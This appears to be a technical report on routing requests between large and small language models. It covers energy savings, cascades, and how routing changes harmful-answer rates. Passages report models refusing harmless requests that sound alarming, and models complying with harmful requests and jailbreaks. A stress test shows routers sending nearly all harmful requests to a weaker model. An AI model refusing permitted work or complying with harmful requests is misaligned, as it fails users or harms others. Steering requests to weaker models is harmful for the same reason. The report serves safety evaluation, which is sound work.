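A router has to choose a model from the request alone, before either model has answered. Developers usually start by running both models on a set of training requests and recording which answers are correct, or which are better. They turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and train a predictor on those numbers. Once deployed, the router embeds each new request, estimates how the models would compare, and picks one by checking the estimate against a threshold set by the operator.

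RouteLLM, released in 2024, is a well-known early example. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, describe how its developers trained it on about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers, and 120,000 more that GPT-4 judged. One version gives each model a score for the request and converts the difference into a probability:

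probability that the large model's answer is better = σ(large model's score − small model's score)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A request with a difference of 1 gets 73%, and one with a difference of −1 gets 27%. With a threshold of 60%, the router would send the first to the large model and the second to the small one. Raising the threshold saves more energy because fewer requests reach the large model.

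In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, a mainly mathematical analysis, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) argue that a router should apply its threshold to the improvement the large model would bring. They imagine two equally common types of request. The large model would raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on the first type and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the second. A router that upgrades every request where the small model's quality is below 0.80 would pick the first type and gain 0.01. Upgrading the second type instead would cost the same and gain 0.19.

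A router also has to distinguish requests the small model can handle from those it can't, and estimates that are accurate on average don't show that it can do this. Suppose the small model is right 90% of the time, the large one 99%, and the operator wants 98%. If the router estimates a 90% chance that the small model will be right on every request, it is correct on average but has no basis for choosing which requests to send to the large model. The operator would have to send about 89% of them there. Even if the large model cost 25 times as much as the small one, this would save only about 11% compared with using the large model for everything.

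### How a cascade works and when it saves energy

In a cascade, the small model answers first and a checker decides whether to return the answer or pass the request to the large model. FrugalGPT, a 2023 system that made the design well known, tries a list of models in order, scores each answer, and returns the first one that scores above its model's threshold.

Seeing an answer gives the checker information that a router doesn't have, but the operator pays for the small model's answer even when it discards it. Let S be the small model's energy per request, K the checker's, L the large model's, and e the share of requests that the cascade passes on. The cascade saves energy when

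S + K + e × L < L, or equivalently e < 1 − (S + K) / L

In the running example, S is 1 and L is 20. If the checker's energy is negligible, the cascade saves energy as long as it passes fewer than 95% of requests to the large model. At 30%, it uses 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units per request and saves 65%. A router that sent the same 30% straight to the large model would use 6.7 units, because it wouldn't run the small model on those requests first. Where the small model uses a quarter of the large model's energy, as in the earlier comparison of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, the limit falls to 75%.

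The condition assumes that the requests passed on to the large model need an average amount of energy, but hard requests often need longer answers. If the 30% passed on need twice the large model's average, the cascade uses 13 units and the saving falls from 65% to 35%. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a router sends 2% of requests to a large model with a 25-fold higher price. Costs would fall by a factor of 16.9 if all requests used the same number of tokens, but by only 1.46 if those sent to the large model used 100 times as many as the others.

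With more than two models, comparing only neighbouring stages can mislead. In another of their examples, three models cost 1, 2 and 100 units, and the checker accepts the first model's answer for only 10% of requests. That is too few to justify the first model when it is compared with the second alone, but removing it raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22 units. The increase occurs because the second model's checker rejects the requests the first model had handled, so they go to the most expensive model.

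*Cluster, Route, Escalate* (Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the two designs. It groups similar training questions and measures each model's error rate and cost on each group. A new question goes to the model chosen for the nearest group. If that isn't the system's strongest model, a small classifier evaluates the answer to determine whether to pass the question on. Questions that match a hard group go straight to the strongest model, so the operator doesn't pay for small-model answers that would probably fail.

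### Routers against the best single model

A router can look efficient compared with a large model but still do worse than a well-chosen medium-sized one. The fair comparison is with the single model that would handle all the requests best, chosen without seeing the test results.

Moslem and colleagues rebuilt FrugalGPT and HybridLLM, an earlier router for two models, and compared them with their own system on 201 telecommunications maths problems. They ran every model on an Nvidia A100 GPU with up to 32 requests at once, and measured time but not energy.

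| System | Correct answers | Time per output token | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrugalGPT | 50.9% | 14.4 ms | 63.7 s |
| HybridLLM | 56.8% | 19.3 ms | 149.2 s |
| Combined router and cascade | 64.2% | 19.1 ms | 139.1 s |
| Gemma 4 26B for everything | 66.3% | 26.3 ms | 36.0 s |

The combined system did better than the two earlier designs and took 27% less time per token than Gemma 4 26B, a single Google model answering without extended reasoning. But Gemma was at least as accurate, and it finished each request in about a quarter of the time because its answers were much shorter. When tuned for time per request instead, the combined system took 28.2 seconds and got 62.3% right, making it 22% faster than Gemma but four points less accurate.

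*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared routers over 18 open models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. The tasks included general knowledge, long conversations, images and time series. The best router averaged 45.5 points, compared with 38.7 for always using the largest model and 37.9 for always using the smallest. The study doesn't separately report a score for the best fixed model, but one router, EloRouter, approximates it by ignoring the request and picking the model with the best overall rating. EloRouter averaged 44.7, so reading each request added less than a point on average, but 16 points on the general tasks.

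The routers' rankings also changed with the weight given to cost. RouterDC came first on general tasks when only quality counted, but tenth of eleven when cost was weighted most heavily. Feng and colleagues measured cost by price, so the router that saves the most money may not save the most electricity.

Routing looks better in *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025). On about 5,200 test questions with answers from 11 models, one version of the router scored 79.4%, while GPT-4, the best single model, scored 81.2%. The router's answers cost $1.41 in total and GPT-4's cost $17.24. These are old models with an unusually wide price range, and routing would save less among models closer in price.

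### A router trained on measured energy

In *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026) trained a router on electricity measurements instead of prices. They ran nine open models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to DeepSeek-R1 32B, on about 3,000 questions from seven benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. They recorded whether each answer was correct and how much GPU energy it took. To measure the energy, they read the power draw of an A100 GPU every 200 milliseconds, subtracted its idle power, and added up the rest.

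Measuring each answer shows that a larger model can use more energy without doing better. One question asks for the average of three guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. Qwen2.5 0.5B answered it correctly using 82 joules. DeepSeek-R1 8B, a model that reasons at length, also answered correctly but used 2,864 joules, 35 times as much. Llama 3.1 8B used 638 joules and got it wrong.

The router is itself a language model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which reads the question and names one of the nine models. Siddiqui and colleagues first trained it to copy the ideal choice on 2,050 questions, which is the model that answered correctly with the least energy. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the router makes several choices for a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. In the main version, a wrong answer scores −1 and a correct one scores

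2 − 0.4 × z

where z runs from 0 for the model that used the least energy on that question to 1 for the model that used the most. The models in between get evenly spaced values. If four models use 85, 95, 280 and 3,800 joules, the step from 85 to 95 counts as much as the step from 280 to 3,800. Ranking keeps the score within a fixed range but hides most of what the measurements show about the size of a saving.

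After the copying stage, the router got 50.2% of 913 new questions right at an average of 823 joules. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 60.9% and average energy to 1,692 joules, because the router chose capable models more often. The table compares this router with three fixed models and two other routers. UniRoute groups similar questions, and the nearest-neighbour router checks which models did well on the most similar training questions.

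| Choice of model | Correct answers | GPU energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B for everything | 64.0% | 282 J |
| Router trained on energy | 60.9% | 1,692 J |
| UniRoute | 61.8% | 2,192 J |
| Nearest-neighbour router | 79.0% | 3,698 J |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B for everything | 79.1% | 4,128 J |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B for everything | 73.5% | 5,112 J |

The main claim is that the new router uses 23% less energy than UniRoute at similar accuracy. But Qwen2.5 7B alone is more accurate than both and uses a sixth of the new router's energy. An operator could have picked it without seeing the test results, because on the training questions it was also the most accurate of the seven models that don't use extended reasoning.

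Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this result but reply that Qwen2.5 7B performs unevenly. It got 26.2% right on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, where their router got 52.4%. An operator with many such requests would have reason to want more than Qwen2.5 7B alone, but could still do better than the trained router by choosing between models at random. Sending a random 37% of questions to DeepSeek-R1 8B and the rest to Qwen2.5 7B would use an average of 1,692 joules, the same as the router, and get about 69.5% right.

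The nearest-neighbour router is easier to justify. It matches the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 8B, the most accurate fixed model, and uses 10% less energy. Splitting questions randomly between DeepSeek-R1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B would give about 77.4% accuracy for the same energy, so choosing the model based on the question adds about 1.6 percentage points.

The energy figures leave out what the routers themselves use. The trained router used about 30 joules per decision in one session and a few hundred in another on the same type of GPU. Including 30 joules per decision shrinks its advantage over UniRoute from 23% to 21%, and including 300 shrinks it to 9%. At 300 joules, the router would also use more than three times as much energy as Qwen2.5 0.5B needed for the jelly bean question. UniRoute itself probably uses little energy because it only has to embed the question.

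The figures also exclude the processors, memory and cooling. Idle power is subtracted, so keeping nine models ready appears to use no energy. Siddiqui and colleagues looked up each chosen model's recorded answer and energy use instead of running the routers on live traffic, so the results don't include model loading, queues or the effect of batching. Maths problems from one benchmark made up 13% of the questions but about half the trained router's energy use, so savings could be quite different for a service that gets fewer of them. None of the seven benchmarks measures harmful answers.

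### How routing changes the number of harmful answers

Compared with using the large model for everything, a router changes only the answers to requests it moves to the small model. The change in harm therefore depends on those requests:

change in harmful output rate = share of all requests moved × (small model's rate of harmful answers − large model's rate), with both rates measured on the moved requests

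Separating harmful from harmless requests gives

change = h × m × (c_small − c_large) + (1 − h) × n × (u_small − u_large)

As before, h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the compliance rate, and u is the rate at which harmless requests get harmful answers. The new terms are m, the share of harmful requests the router moves to the small model, and n, the share of harmless requests it moves there.

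In the running example, u is zero, so only the first part matters. With compliance rates of 20% and 5%, each of the 1,000 harmful requests that moves adds 0.15 harmful answers on average. Suppose the router moves 70% of the 99,000 harmless requests and its overhead is negligible.

| Harmful requests sent to the small model | Harmful answers | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 185 | 66.7% |
| 70% | 155 | 66.5% |
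| 10% | 65 | 65.9% |
| None | 50 | 65.8% |

The first and third rows differ by 120 harmful answers but by less than a percentage point of energy, because harmful requests are only 1% of the traffic. The operator could send all harmful requests to the large model and keep almost all of the saving. To add no more than ten harmful answers, the router could send at most 6.7% of harmful requests to the small model.

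The table assumes that the models comply with the moved requests at the same rates as with harmful requests in general. That may not hold in practice, so m alone could give a misleading estimate of the added harm. In Pal's tests, Qwen2.5 7B's compliance rate was 7 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 72B's on plain harmful requests and 39 points higher on jailbreaks, so moving one jailbreak would add about as much expected harm as moving five or six plain requests. A router that moved a tenth of the harmful requests could still cause most of the possible increase if those were the requests on which the models' compliance differed most.

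A smaller model can also be less harmful than a larger one. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was less harmful than the larger Opus 4.1, so sending more of the harmful requests to Haiku 4.5 would have reduced harm, provided they resembled the test requests.

The router also moves 69,300 harmless requests. One extra harmful answer per thousand of them would add about 69 to the total, and each extra percentage point of over-refusal would mean another 693 were refused.

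Elbakoury and colleagues recommend setting a minimum quality for each group of requests, much like the rule against an increase in any category of harm. In their example, a small model answers 99% of requests correctly but fails on every question about a certain type of drug interaction.

### Why difficulty is a poor guide to risk

Most routers estimate whether the small model can do the job. Many harmful requests are easy, since a small model can write a threatening message or a racist joke as competently as a large one. A router that measures only difficulty will therefore tend to send them to the small model. The effect on safety depends on whether the small model is more likely to comply, which a request's difficulty doesn't reveal.

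Kassem and colleagues tested this on three versions of RouteLLM, each with a different predictor. They gave the routers 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, along with simple problems such as 15 − 62. The large model was GPT-4o, and the small one was Mistral 7B, an early open model.

| Router | Harmful requests sent to the large model | Simple arithmetic sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (the scoring formula above) | 4% | 100% |
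| BERT, a small text classifier | 8% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 48% | 100% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

The first two routers sent arithmetic problems to the large model even though the small one could solve them, and sent nearly all the harmful requests to the small model. They seem to have routed requests by subject more than by difficulty. In the same study, two commercial routers that chose between other pairs of models sent about 69% and 10% of harmful requests to the larger model in each pair.

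The consequences were severe because the two models behaved very differently. A language model judged that Mistral complied with every harmful request and that GPT-4o complied with none of the plain ones. By the formula above, moving 96% of the plain requests to Mistral would raise the compliance rate from zero to 96%. Sending each to a random model would have raised it to 50%. With one type of jailbreak, GPT-4o complied 60% of the time, so routing could add at most 40 percentage points.

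The test used only 50 requests, so the 4% represents two requests, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. In separate results for the matrix factorization router, the share of requests that reached GPT-4o ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on whether the request was plain or one of two types of jailbreak. The pattern is clear enough, but the exact rates aren't reliable. Mistral 7B is also an extreme choice of small model, and the same routing decisions would do much less damage with one that refused harmful requests well.

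The router's training data may explain the pattern. Of the 48 harmful requests that went to Mistral, 45 closely resembled examples in that data. People comparing two answers may sometimes prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, which would teach a router that the more cautious model does worse on such requests. Kassem and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

Other routers use richer descriptions of a request but still leave out harm. Agrawal and Gupta list features such as the type of task, its difficulty, the knowledge it needs and the expected form of the answer, but none for whether the operator should fulfil the request. Adding more questions from the same benchmarks would not fix this, because a benchmark of maths and general knowledge contains few requests that a model should refuse.

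Elbakoury and colleagues treat risk as a separate signal. "Is this contract valid?" is a short question, but a wrong answer could be expensive, so they suggest a fixed rule that sends legal, medical and security questions to a stronger model. This rule would cover some dangerous requests, but it helps only if the large model is safer on those subjects. It would also miss harassment or fraud written in everyday language. Some developers now train routers on safety as well as quality.

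Users can influence which model receives their request, so an operator needs to test every model that a request can reach. The safest arrangement is to use a small model that would comply with acceptably few harmful requests even if it received all of them, so that the operator doesn't have to rely on the router for protection.

### Whether a cascade's check catches harmful answers

A cascade seems to have an advantage in catching harmful output because its checker screens the small model's answer before the user sees it, but most checkers are built to detect mistakes. A checker trained to detect wrong answers might accept instructions for a scam if they are fluent, complete and relevant. It might also reject the small model's refusals, since refusing to answer a maths problem, for example, counts as a failure.

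The two decisions have different effects. Suppose the large model complies with 5% of harmful requests regardless of what the small model did. For the 1,000 harmful requests in the running example, the extreme cases are:

| | Checker accepts refusals | Checker passes refusals to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts harmful answers | 200 harmful answers | 240 harmful answers |
| Checker passes harmful answers to the large model | 10 harmful answers | 50 harmful answers |

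In the worst case, the cascade gives harmful answers to more requests than either model would alone. It keeps the small model's 200 harmful answers and sends the 800 requests that the small model refused to the large model, which may comply with some of them. In the best case, a request gets a harmful answer only if both models comply.

Real models would probably fall between these extremes, because the same harmful requests tend to get past both models. If the small model complies with every request that the large one would, the worst case falls to 200 and the best rises to 50. Elbakoury and colleagues similarly point out that a large model's average quality on all traffic doesn't predict its quality in a cascade, where it handles only what the checker rejects.

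Results from Moslem and colleagues give some indication of what checkers learn. They trained their checker only on whether answers were correct, and gave it the question, the answer and the answer's length. On a multiple-choice telecommunications test, passing the answers it rejected to the large model gave 73.5% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for passing on the same number at random. On telecommunications maths problems, its advantage over random choice was 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant. On competition maths, it reached 83.1%, compared with 77.0% for random choice, but passing on the longest answers gave 84.1%.

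A checker that relies heavily on length would be unlikely to stop a short harmful answer. Simpler checks can also miss bad answers. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a system that extracts details from invoices and checks that the date is valid and the total is a number. A wrong account number or an invented total would still pass, because the system checks only the form of the answer.

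Neither study tested its check on harmful requests, so neither measured how often harmful answers pass. The argument is strongest for checkers trained on correctness or format. It is weaker for general language models with their own safety training, which might reject a scam script even if the operator asked them to judge only quality. Passing refusals on to the large model also has a benefit, because it gives users a second chance when the small model refuses a harmless request.

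An operator can test its own cascade by collecting harmful answers from the small model and counting how many the checker accepts. It should do the same with refusals, counting correct and mistaken ones separately. The checker's overall accuracy can't replace these counts, because harmful requests are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect that figure much.

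## Routing that takes the risk of a request into account

One way to improve a router that predicts only usefulness is to have it also estimate each request's risk and use that estimate when choosing a model. Zhang and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University built SCRouter to do this, and it performs much better than earlier routers on a mix of ordinary and risky requests. However, they did not compare it with a single well-chosen model, which a separate study of safety routing finds hard to beat when new kinds of harmful request arrive.

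### How SCRouter chooses

SCRouter chooses a model and a limit on the length of its answer together. Zhang and colleagues divide requests into utility queries, which are ordinary requests, and security queries, where the model should refuse or resist something harmful. A model's rank depended on the kind of query. Of the 12 models they tested, Foundation-Sec-8B, a Cisco model specialised in security, ranked first on security queries and ninth on utility queries, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth on security and fourth on utility.

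Utility and security scores also respond differently to the limit on output length. Qwen3-Coder-30B's utility score rose from 10.4% to 79.4% as the limit increased to about 4,000 tokens. Its security score peaked at a limit of 120 tokens, where its utility score was 40.5%. A short limit leaves enough room for a refusal but less room for harmful output.

A small text encoder computes an embedding of each incoming request. A logistic regression probe converts the embedding into w, the estimated probability that the request is a security query. For each pairing of model and limit, another component estimates the probability π that the model will finish its answer within the limit.

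Separate predictors then estimate the usefulness (U) and security (S) of the answer from each pairing. Each of them combines two cases:

predicted score = π × score if finished + (1 − π) × score if cut off

Usefulness and security need separate estimates because an unfinished maths solution is rarely useful, while an unfinished reply to a harmful request is often still safe. The usefulness predictor is trained only on utility queries and the security predictor only on security queries, so no training query needs both labels.

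The router combines the two scores according to the kind of request it thinks it has:

Q = (1 − w) × U + w × S

It then chooses the pairing with the highest value of

(1 − μ) × Q − μ × C

Here C is the expected cost as a fraction of a fixed reference cost, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. With a higher μ, SCRouter gives up more quality to save money. It calculates C from token counts and each model's listed price, so it optimises for price rather than electricity use.

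### Two requests through the rule

Suppose an operator sets μ to 0.2 and offers three pairings. One user asks how to declare rent from a spare room on a tax return, and the probe gives w = 0.05. Another asks for a telephone script to defraud pensioners, and the probe gives w = 0.95. SCRouter would normally predict different scores for the two requests, but this example uses the same invented scores for both to show the effect of w alone.

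| Pairing | U | S | C | Value for the tax question | Value for the fraud script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 100 tokens | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.265 | **0.733** |
| Small model, 1,000 tokens | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.486 | 0.702 |
| Large model, 1,000 tokens | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.596** | 0.524 |

For the tax question, the large model's Q is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.895, and its value is 0.8 × 0.895 − 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.596. The tax question therefore goes to the large model, and the fraud request goes to the small model, where the response can be little longer than a refusal.

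The result depends heavily on the probe's accuracy. If the probe wrongly gave the fraud request a w of 0.05, as for an ordinary request, the large model would answer, and the predicted chance of a harmful answer would rise from 5% to 20%. If it wrongly gave a w of 0.95 to a nurse's question about a dangerous dose of a common drug, the small model would answer in at most 100 tokens, with a predicted usefulness of 0.30.

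Cost can also outweigh safety. If the large model were the safer one on the fraud request, with a security score of 0.98, the rule would still choose the small model at 100 tokens, even though the chance of harm would be 5% instead of 2%. The operator would have to lower μ below about 0.09 for the rule to choose the large model. An operator with a fixed limit on extra harmful answers would need to exclude the riskier pairings before the router compares the rest on cost.

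The probe also doesn't estimate how much damage a bad answer would do. It could give the same w to a request for an insult and a request for help with a weapon. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models, recommends routing requests partly by how severe a failure would be, and keeping the option to pass a request to a stronger model after the first one has started to answer.

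### What SCRouter's benchmark measures

To train and test the router, Zhang and colleagues built SCRouterBench, a set of 38,869 requests. About half (19,882) are utility queries from six datasets covering knowledge, maths, reasoning and instruction following. The other 18,987 are security queries of nine kinds. Twelve open models with 0.8 billion to 70 billion parameters answered every request under 12 length settings: 11 stated limits from 10 to 4,000 tokens, and a default with no stated limit. This gives 144 scored answers for each request, so a researcher can test a new router by looking up the answers it would have chosen.

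The security score measures more than how often a model complies with harmful requests. Harmful requests and requests for help with cyberattacks make up only 29% of the security queries. Others test whether a model agrees with a stereotype, leaks personal information or obeys an instruction planted by an attacker. One kind asks the model to predict people's incomes, and another asks whether an action is morally wrong. Better answers to those two kinds would raise a router's security score without preventing any harmful answers of the kind relevant to this cost comparison.

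Zhang and colleagues measure each router by the percentage of the gap it closes between random choice and a perfect router, which would know all 144 scores in advance. They vary μ and average the results over a range of costs. The table shows this percentage for two versions of SCRouter and three earlier routers. "Familiar" requests come from the same sources as the training data, and the 2,753 "unseen" requests come from nine other sources.

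| Router | Familiar: all | Familiar: utility | Familiar: security | Unseen: all | Unseen: utility | Unseen: security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter, large encoder | 60.9% | 52.9% | 72.0% | 48.1% | 49.6% | 47.3% |
| SCRouter, medium encoder | 60.5% | 52.9% | 70.9% | 50.2% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| R2-Router | 48.0% | 49.4% | 39.1% | 15.6% | 32.5% | 0.3% |
| CARROT, nearest neighbours | 42.1% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 23.7% | 34.1% | 1.2% |
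| RADAR, linear rule | 39.2% | 44.9% | 27.4% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 19.9% |

R2-Router is the best competing router on familiar requests. It uses the same encoder as the large version of SCRouter and chooses among the same 144 pairings, but with a single quality score. SCRouter beats it by 3.5 points on utility queries and 32.9 on security queries. When Zhang and colleagues merged SCRouter's two predictors into one, its overall recovery fell from 60.9% to 49.9%, close to R2-Router's. When they kept both predictors but gave every request the same w, recovery fell only to 54.0%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from predicting usefulness and security separately.

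### New sources of risky requests

SCRouter's recovery on security queries falls from 72.0% to 47.3% on unseen sources. Competing routers do even worse on these queries, with R2-Router barely better than random choice and four others worse than random.

Much of SCRouter's fall comes from the probe, which correctly identifies 99.6% of familiar security queries but only 74.2% of unseen ones. The probe may have partly learned to recognize the training datasets, since security queries in each dataset often share a format. It correctly identifies 86.7% of unseen utility queries and treats the rest, roughly one ordinary request in eight, as security queries.

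Suppose an operator in the running example, where the large model is the safer one, used the probe alone, sending every flagged request to the large model and 70% of the rest to the small one. At the error rates for unseen sources, the probe would miss 258 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and about 181 of those would go to the small model. The service would give about 77 harmful answers, compared with 155 for a router that ignored risk and 50 for the large model alone. The energy saving would be 57% instead of 66.5%, because the probe would also flag about 13,000 harmless requests. To keep harmful answers within ten of the large model's total, the probe would have to catch about 90% of harmful requests.

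Zhang and colleagues also trained SCRouter on 14 of its 15 training sources and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each source. Its three versions recovered 50.5% to 54.9% of the gap on average, compared with 34.7% for RADAR, the best of the other routers. The version with the smallest encoder did best, possibly because a larger encoder fits the training sources too closely. SCRouter's advantage over other routers therefore seems to hold up fairly well on requests from new sources.

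It is less clear whether SCRouter would beat a fixed pairing. Zhang and colleagues report that the best fixed pairing falls well below the perfect router on every kind of query, but they don't compare SCRouter with a fixed pairing chosen on training data. Random choice is a weak baseline on this benchmark because it includes pairings with a limit of 10 tokens, which can answer few ordinary questions properly and which an operator could avoid without a router.

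### A fair and an unfair baseline

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines how the verdict on a safety router depends on which fixed model it is compared with. The fair baseline is the model with the lowest rate of harmful answers on the training requests, which an operator could pick before seeing any new traffic. The unfair baseline is the model with the lowest rate on the test requests, which nobody could identify until the test was over.

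Comparing a router with whichever model scored safest on the test is unfair, because that model's score partly reflects luck. Suppose two models each comply with 10% of harmful requests in the long run, and a researcher tests both on 100 requests. One might comply with 8 and the other with 12. If the models' failures are independent, the lower result will average about 8.3%. With ten such models, the lowest will average about 5.7%. The router has to choose a model without seeing the test results, so its score isn't lowered in this way.

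The unfair baseline also benefits from knowing which model suits the new requests. A model that was safest on fraud and harassment might not be safest on weapons. Bhatti and Vaddina show that the average advantage of hindsight is the sum of these two effects, and they derive a limit for each:

advantage from luck ≤ √(ln k / 2n)

advantage from knowing the new requests ≤ √(ln k / 2t) + 2Δ

In these formulas, k is the number of models, n the number of test requests, t the number of training requests, and Δ the largest change in any model's true compliance rate between the two sets. If the test requests come from the same mix as the training requests, Δ is zero. The formulas give upper limits, so they show where the advantage can come from but not how large it will be.

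*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) had already proved that this kind of hindsight favours the fixed model in measurements of accuracy. Bhatti and Vaddina measured the size of the effect for harmful answers, using published HELM Safety results in which 44 models responded to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two automated judges labelled it harmful.

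When they split the requests at random into training and test sets, choosing the best fixed model with hindsight lowered the compliance rate by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the number of models. When the test set contained whole categories that were absent from training, it lowered the rate by 4.5 to 11.3 points. In the running example of 1,000 harmful requests, that means 3 to 30 fewer harmful answers for a familiar mix of requests and 45 to 113 fewer for new categories.

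### When the router becomes a fixed model

The router in this study predicts how likely each model is to give a harmful answer, based on the words in the request, and picks the model with the lowest score. Bhatti and Vaddina let the training data decide how strongly it should respond to each request:

score = λ × predicted harm on this request + (1 − λ) × the model's average predicted harm

With λ at 1, the router relies entirely on its predictions for the request. With λ at 0, every request gets the same model.

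The table gives average compliance rates on new categories for pools of different sizes drawn from the 44 models. The figures come from a separate run of the test, in which the advantage of hindsight starts at 4.3 points instead of 4.5.

| Models in the pool | Fixed model chosen with hindsight | Fixed model chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
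| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router appears to fail at every pool size when compared with the unfair baseline. It does slightly better than the fair baseline on average, but its median gain is exactly zero. In 82% to 91% of tests with small pools, it sent every new request to the model the fair baseline had already chosen.

Even the average gain comes almost entirely from something other than routing requests individually. Tuning on the training data nearly always set λ to zero, which made the router another way of choosing one model. A fixed choice based on the router's average predictions accounts for 98.2% of its gain in pools of two models, and all of it in larger pools. An operator could therefore get nearly all of the gain by using the predictions once to pick a model, then sending every request to that model.

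The router did much better with random splits, where new requests came from familiar categories. Its compliance rate was 1.5 to 3.6 points lower than even the unfair baseline's, and it usually spread requests over several models. It could learn which category a request belonged to and which model handled that category best. Its predictions were also much more accurate. Given one request that had drawn a harmful answer from a model and one that had not, it rated the first as riskier 86% of the time (a measure called AUROC), compared with 65% for new categories and 50% for guessing.

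Bhatti and Vaddina simulated routers of different accuracy and estimated that a router with λ fixed at 1 would need an AUROC of about 0.79 to match the fair baseline in pools of two models, and 0.68 in the full pool of 44. A better text encoder helps a little. One with 8 billion parameters reached 0.690 on new categories, just above the requirement for the full pool, while a version half that size narrowly missed it. Using the larger encoder would add about 1.2% to the price of a typical answer from the cheapest model in the pool. Bhatti and Vaddina didn't run a router with that encoder, so this is weak evidence that one would help.

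The router did worst on the riskiest requests. In another analysis, Bhatti and Vaddina grouped requests by the share of models that gave harmful answers. Among requests where the router departed from the fair baseline, doing so raised harm by less than one percentage point when fewer than 15% of models failed, and by 33 points when 50% to 70% failed. Some of that increase is automatic because the riskier groups have more harm to add, but the increase remained after they adjusted for each group's average.

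### How far the result extends

Only one of the seven sets of safety results that Bhatti and Vaddina examined clearly shows the large effect of new categories. The table shows how much hindsight helped the fixed model in four of the seven sets, for pools of two models.

| Safety results | Models | Familiar mix | New groups of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 44 | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
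| SORRY-Bench | 43 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 | 0.02 points | 0.5 points |
| HarmBench | 19 | 0.06 points | 0.2 points |

In the remaining three, the advantage was under 0.7 points with new groups, and Bhatti and Vaddina's own statistical test showed no clear effect. Some models gave no harmful answers at all in those three, so even a choice made with hindsight could do little better. Before seeing the AIR-Bench results, Bhatti and Vaddina had predicted an advantage of at least 2 points, but it was about a quarter of that.

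The HELM figure also depends on which requests are included and which judge labels the answers. Copyright requests make up 100 of the 393, and leaving them out cuts the difference between new and familiar categories from 4.1 points to 1.1. With all 44 models in the pool, the advantage of hindsight is 11.3 points when either judge can label an answer harmful, but 1.2 points under one of the judges alone. In small pools, the effect went in the same direction under both judges, so an operator can reasonably expect hindsight to matter more when requests change, but not by any particular number of points.

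In ordinary routing, choosing the best single model in hindsight can be harmless. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a benchmark with 33 models and 21 datasets, chooses its best single model this way and finds that several recent routers, including commercial ones, don't reliably beat a simple baseline. Bhatti and Vaddina checked its published results for 20 models and found that hindsight gave the chosen model no advantage in the full pool, so an unfair comparison doesn't explain those routers' disappointing results.

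### The safest model may refuse too much

Sending every request to one fixed model is simple, but the safest model may be unpleasant to use. In HELM Safety, the model with the lowest compliance rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. It ranked 37th of 44 models, counting from the fewest needless refusals.

Those refusals occurred on XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be much lower. If 1% of the 99,000 harmless requests in the running example sounded alarming, and the median model refused 5% of those, it would refuse about 50 requests. The safest model would refuse about 80. An operator might accept 30 extra refusals if they prevented 100 harmful answers, but not if they prevented only five.

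A router could help most by keeping an overcautious model away from ordinary users, but SCRouter's results don't establish that it does this. Its utility queries are mostly exam questions, maths problems and everyday instructions, and they don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probe would be most likely to give those requests a high w, and the router would then favour models and length limits that suit refusals.

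### Whether the two papers conflict

SCRouter beats every rival router, but Bhatti and Vaddina find in *False Floors* that a router performs almost no better than a fixed model. Both findings can be true because Zhang and colleagues measure improvement over random choice, while *False Floors* measures it over the best fixed model.

With all 44 models in the HELM results, random choice would give harmful answers to 33.6% of the requests, and a perfect router to none. The fairly chosen fixed model gave them to 11.3%, so using one model for every request recovered about two-thirds of that gap. That is more than SCRouter's overall 60.9%, so recovering 60.9% of the gap isn't enough to prove that routing is worthwhile. The comparison doesn't show that a fixed model would beat SCRouter, because the two percentages come from different tests and the HELM one ignores cost.

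Shihab and colleagues instead used the best fixed model as the baseline, testing eight small models on knowledge, reasoning and maths. A perfect router would have improved accuracy over that baseline by 9.7 to 30.7 points, but the best real router achieved only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. After they corrected for choosing the best of 11 policies, the results no longer ruled out a gain of zero. A perfect router uses information about which model happened to be right, and the request itself may not contain that information.

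The routers in these papers also have different tasks. The HELM test contains only harmful requests, so no router could beat a model that refuses everything. SCRouter also has to answer maths problems, and the model that was best at security was ninth at utility. A router is more useful when no single model is good at both. But much of that benefit could come from recognising the kind of request and always using the same model for each kind.

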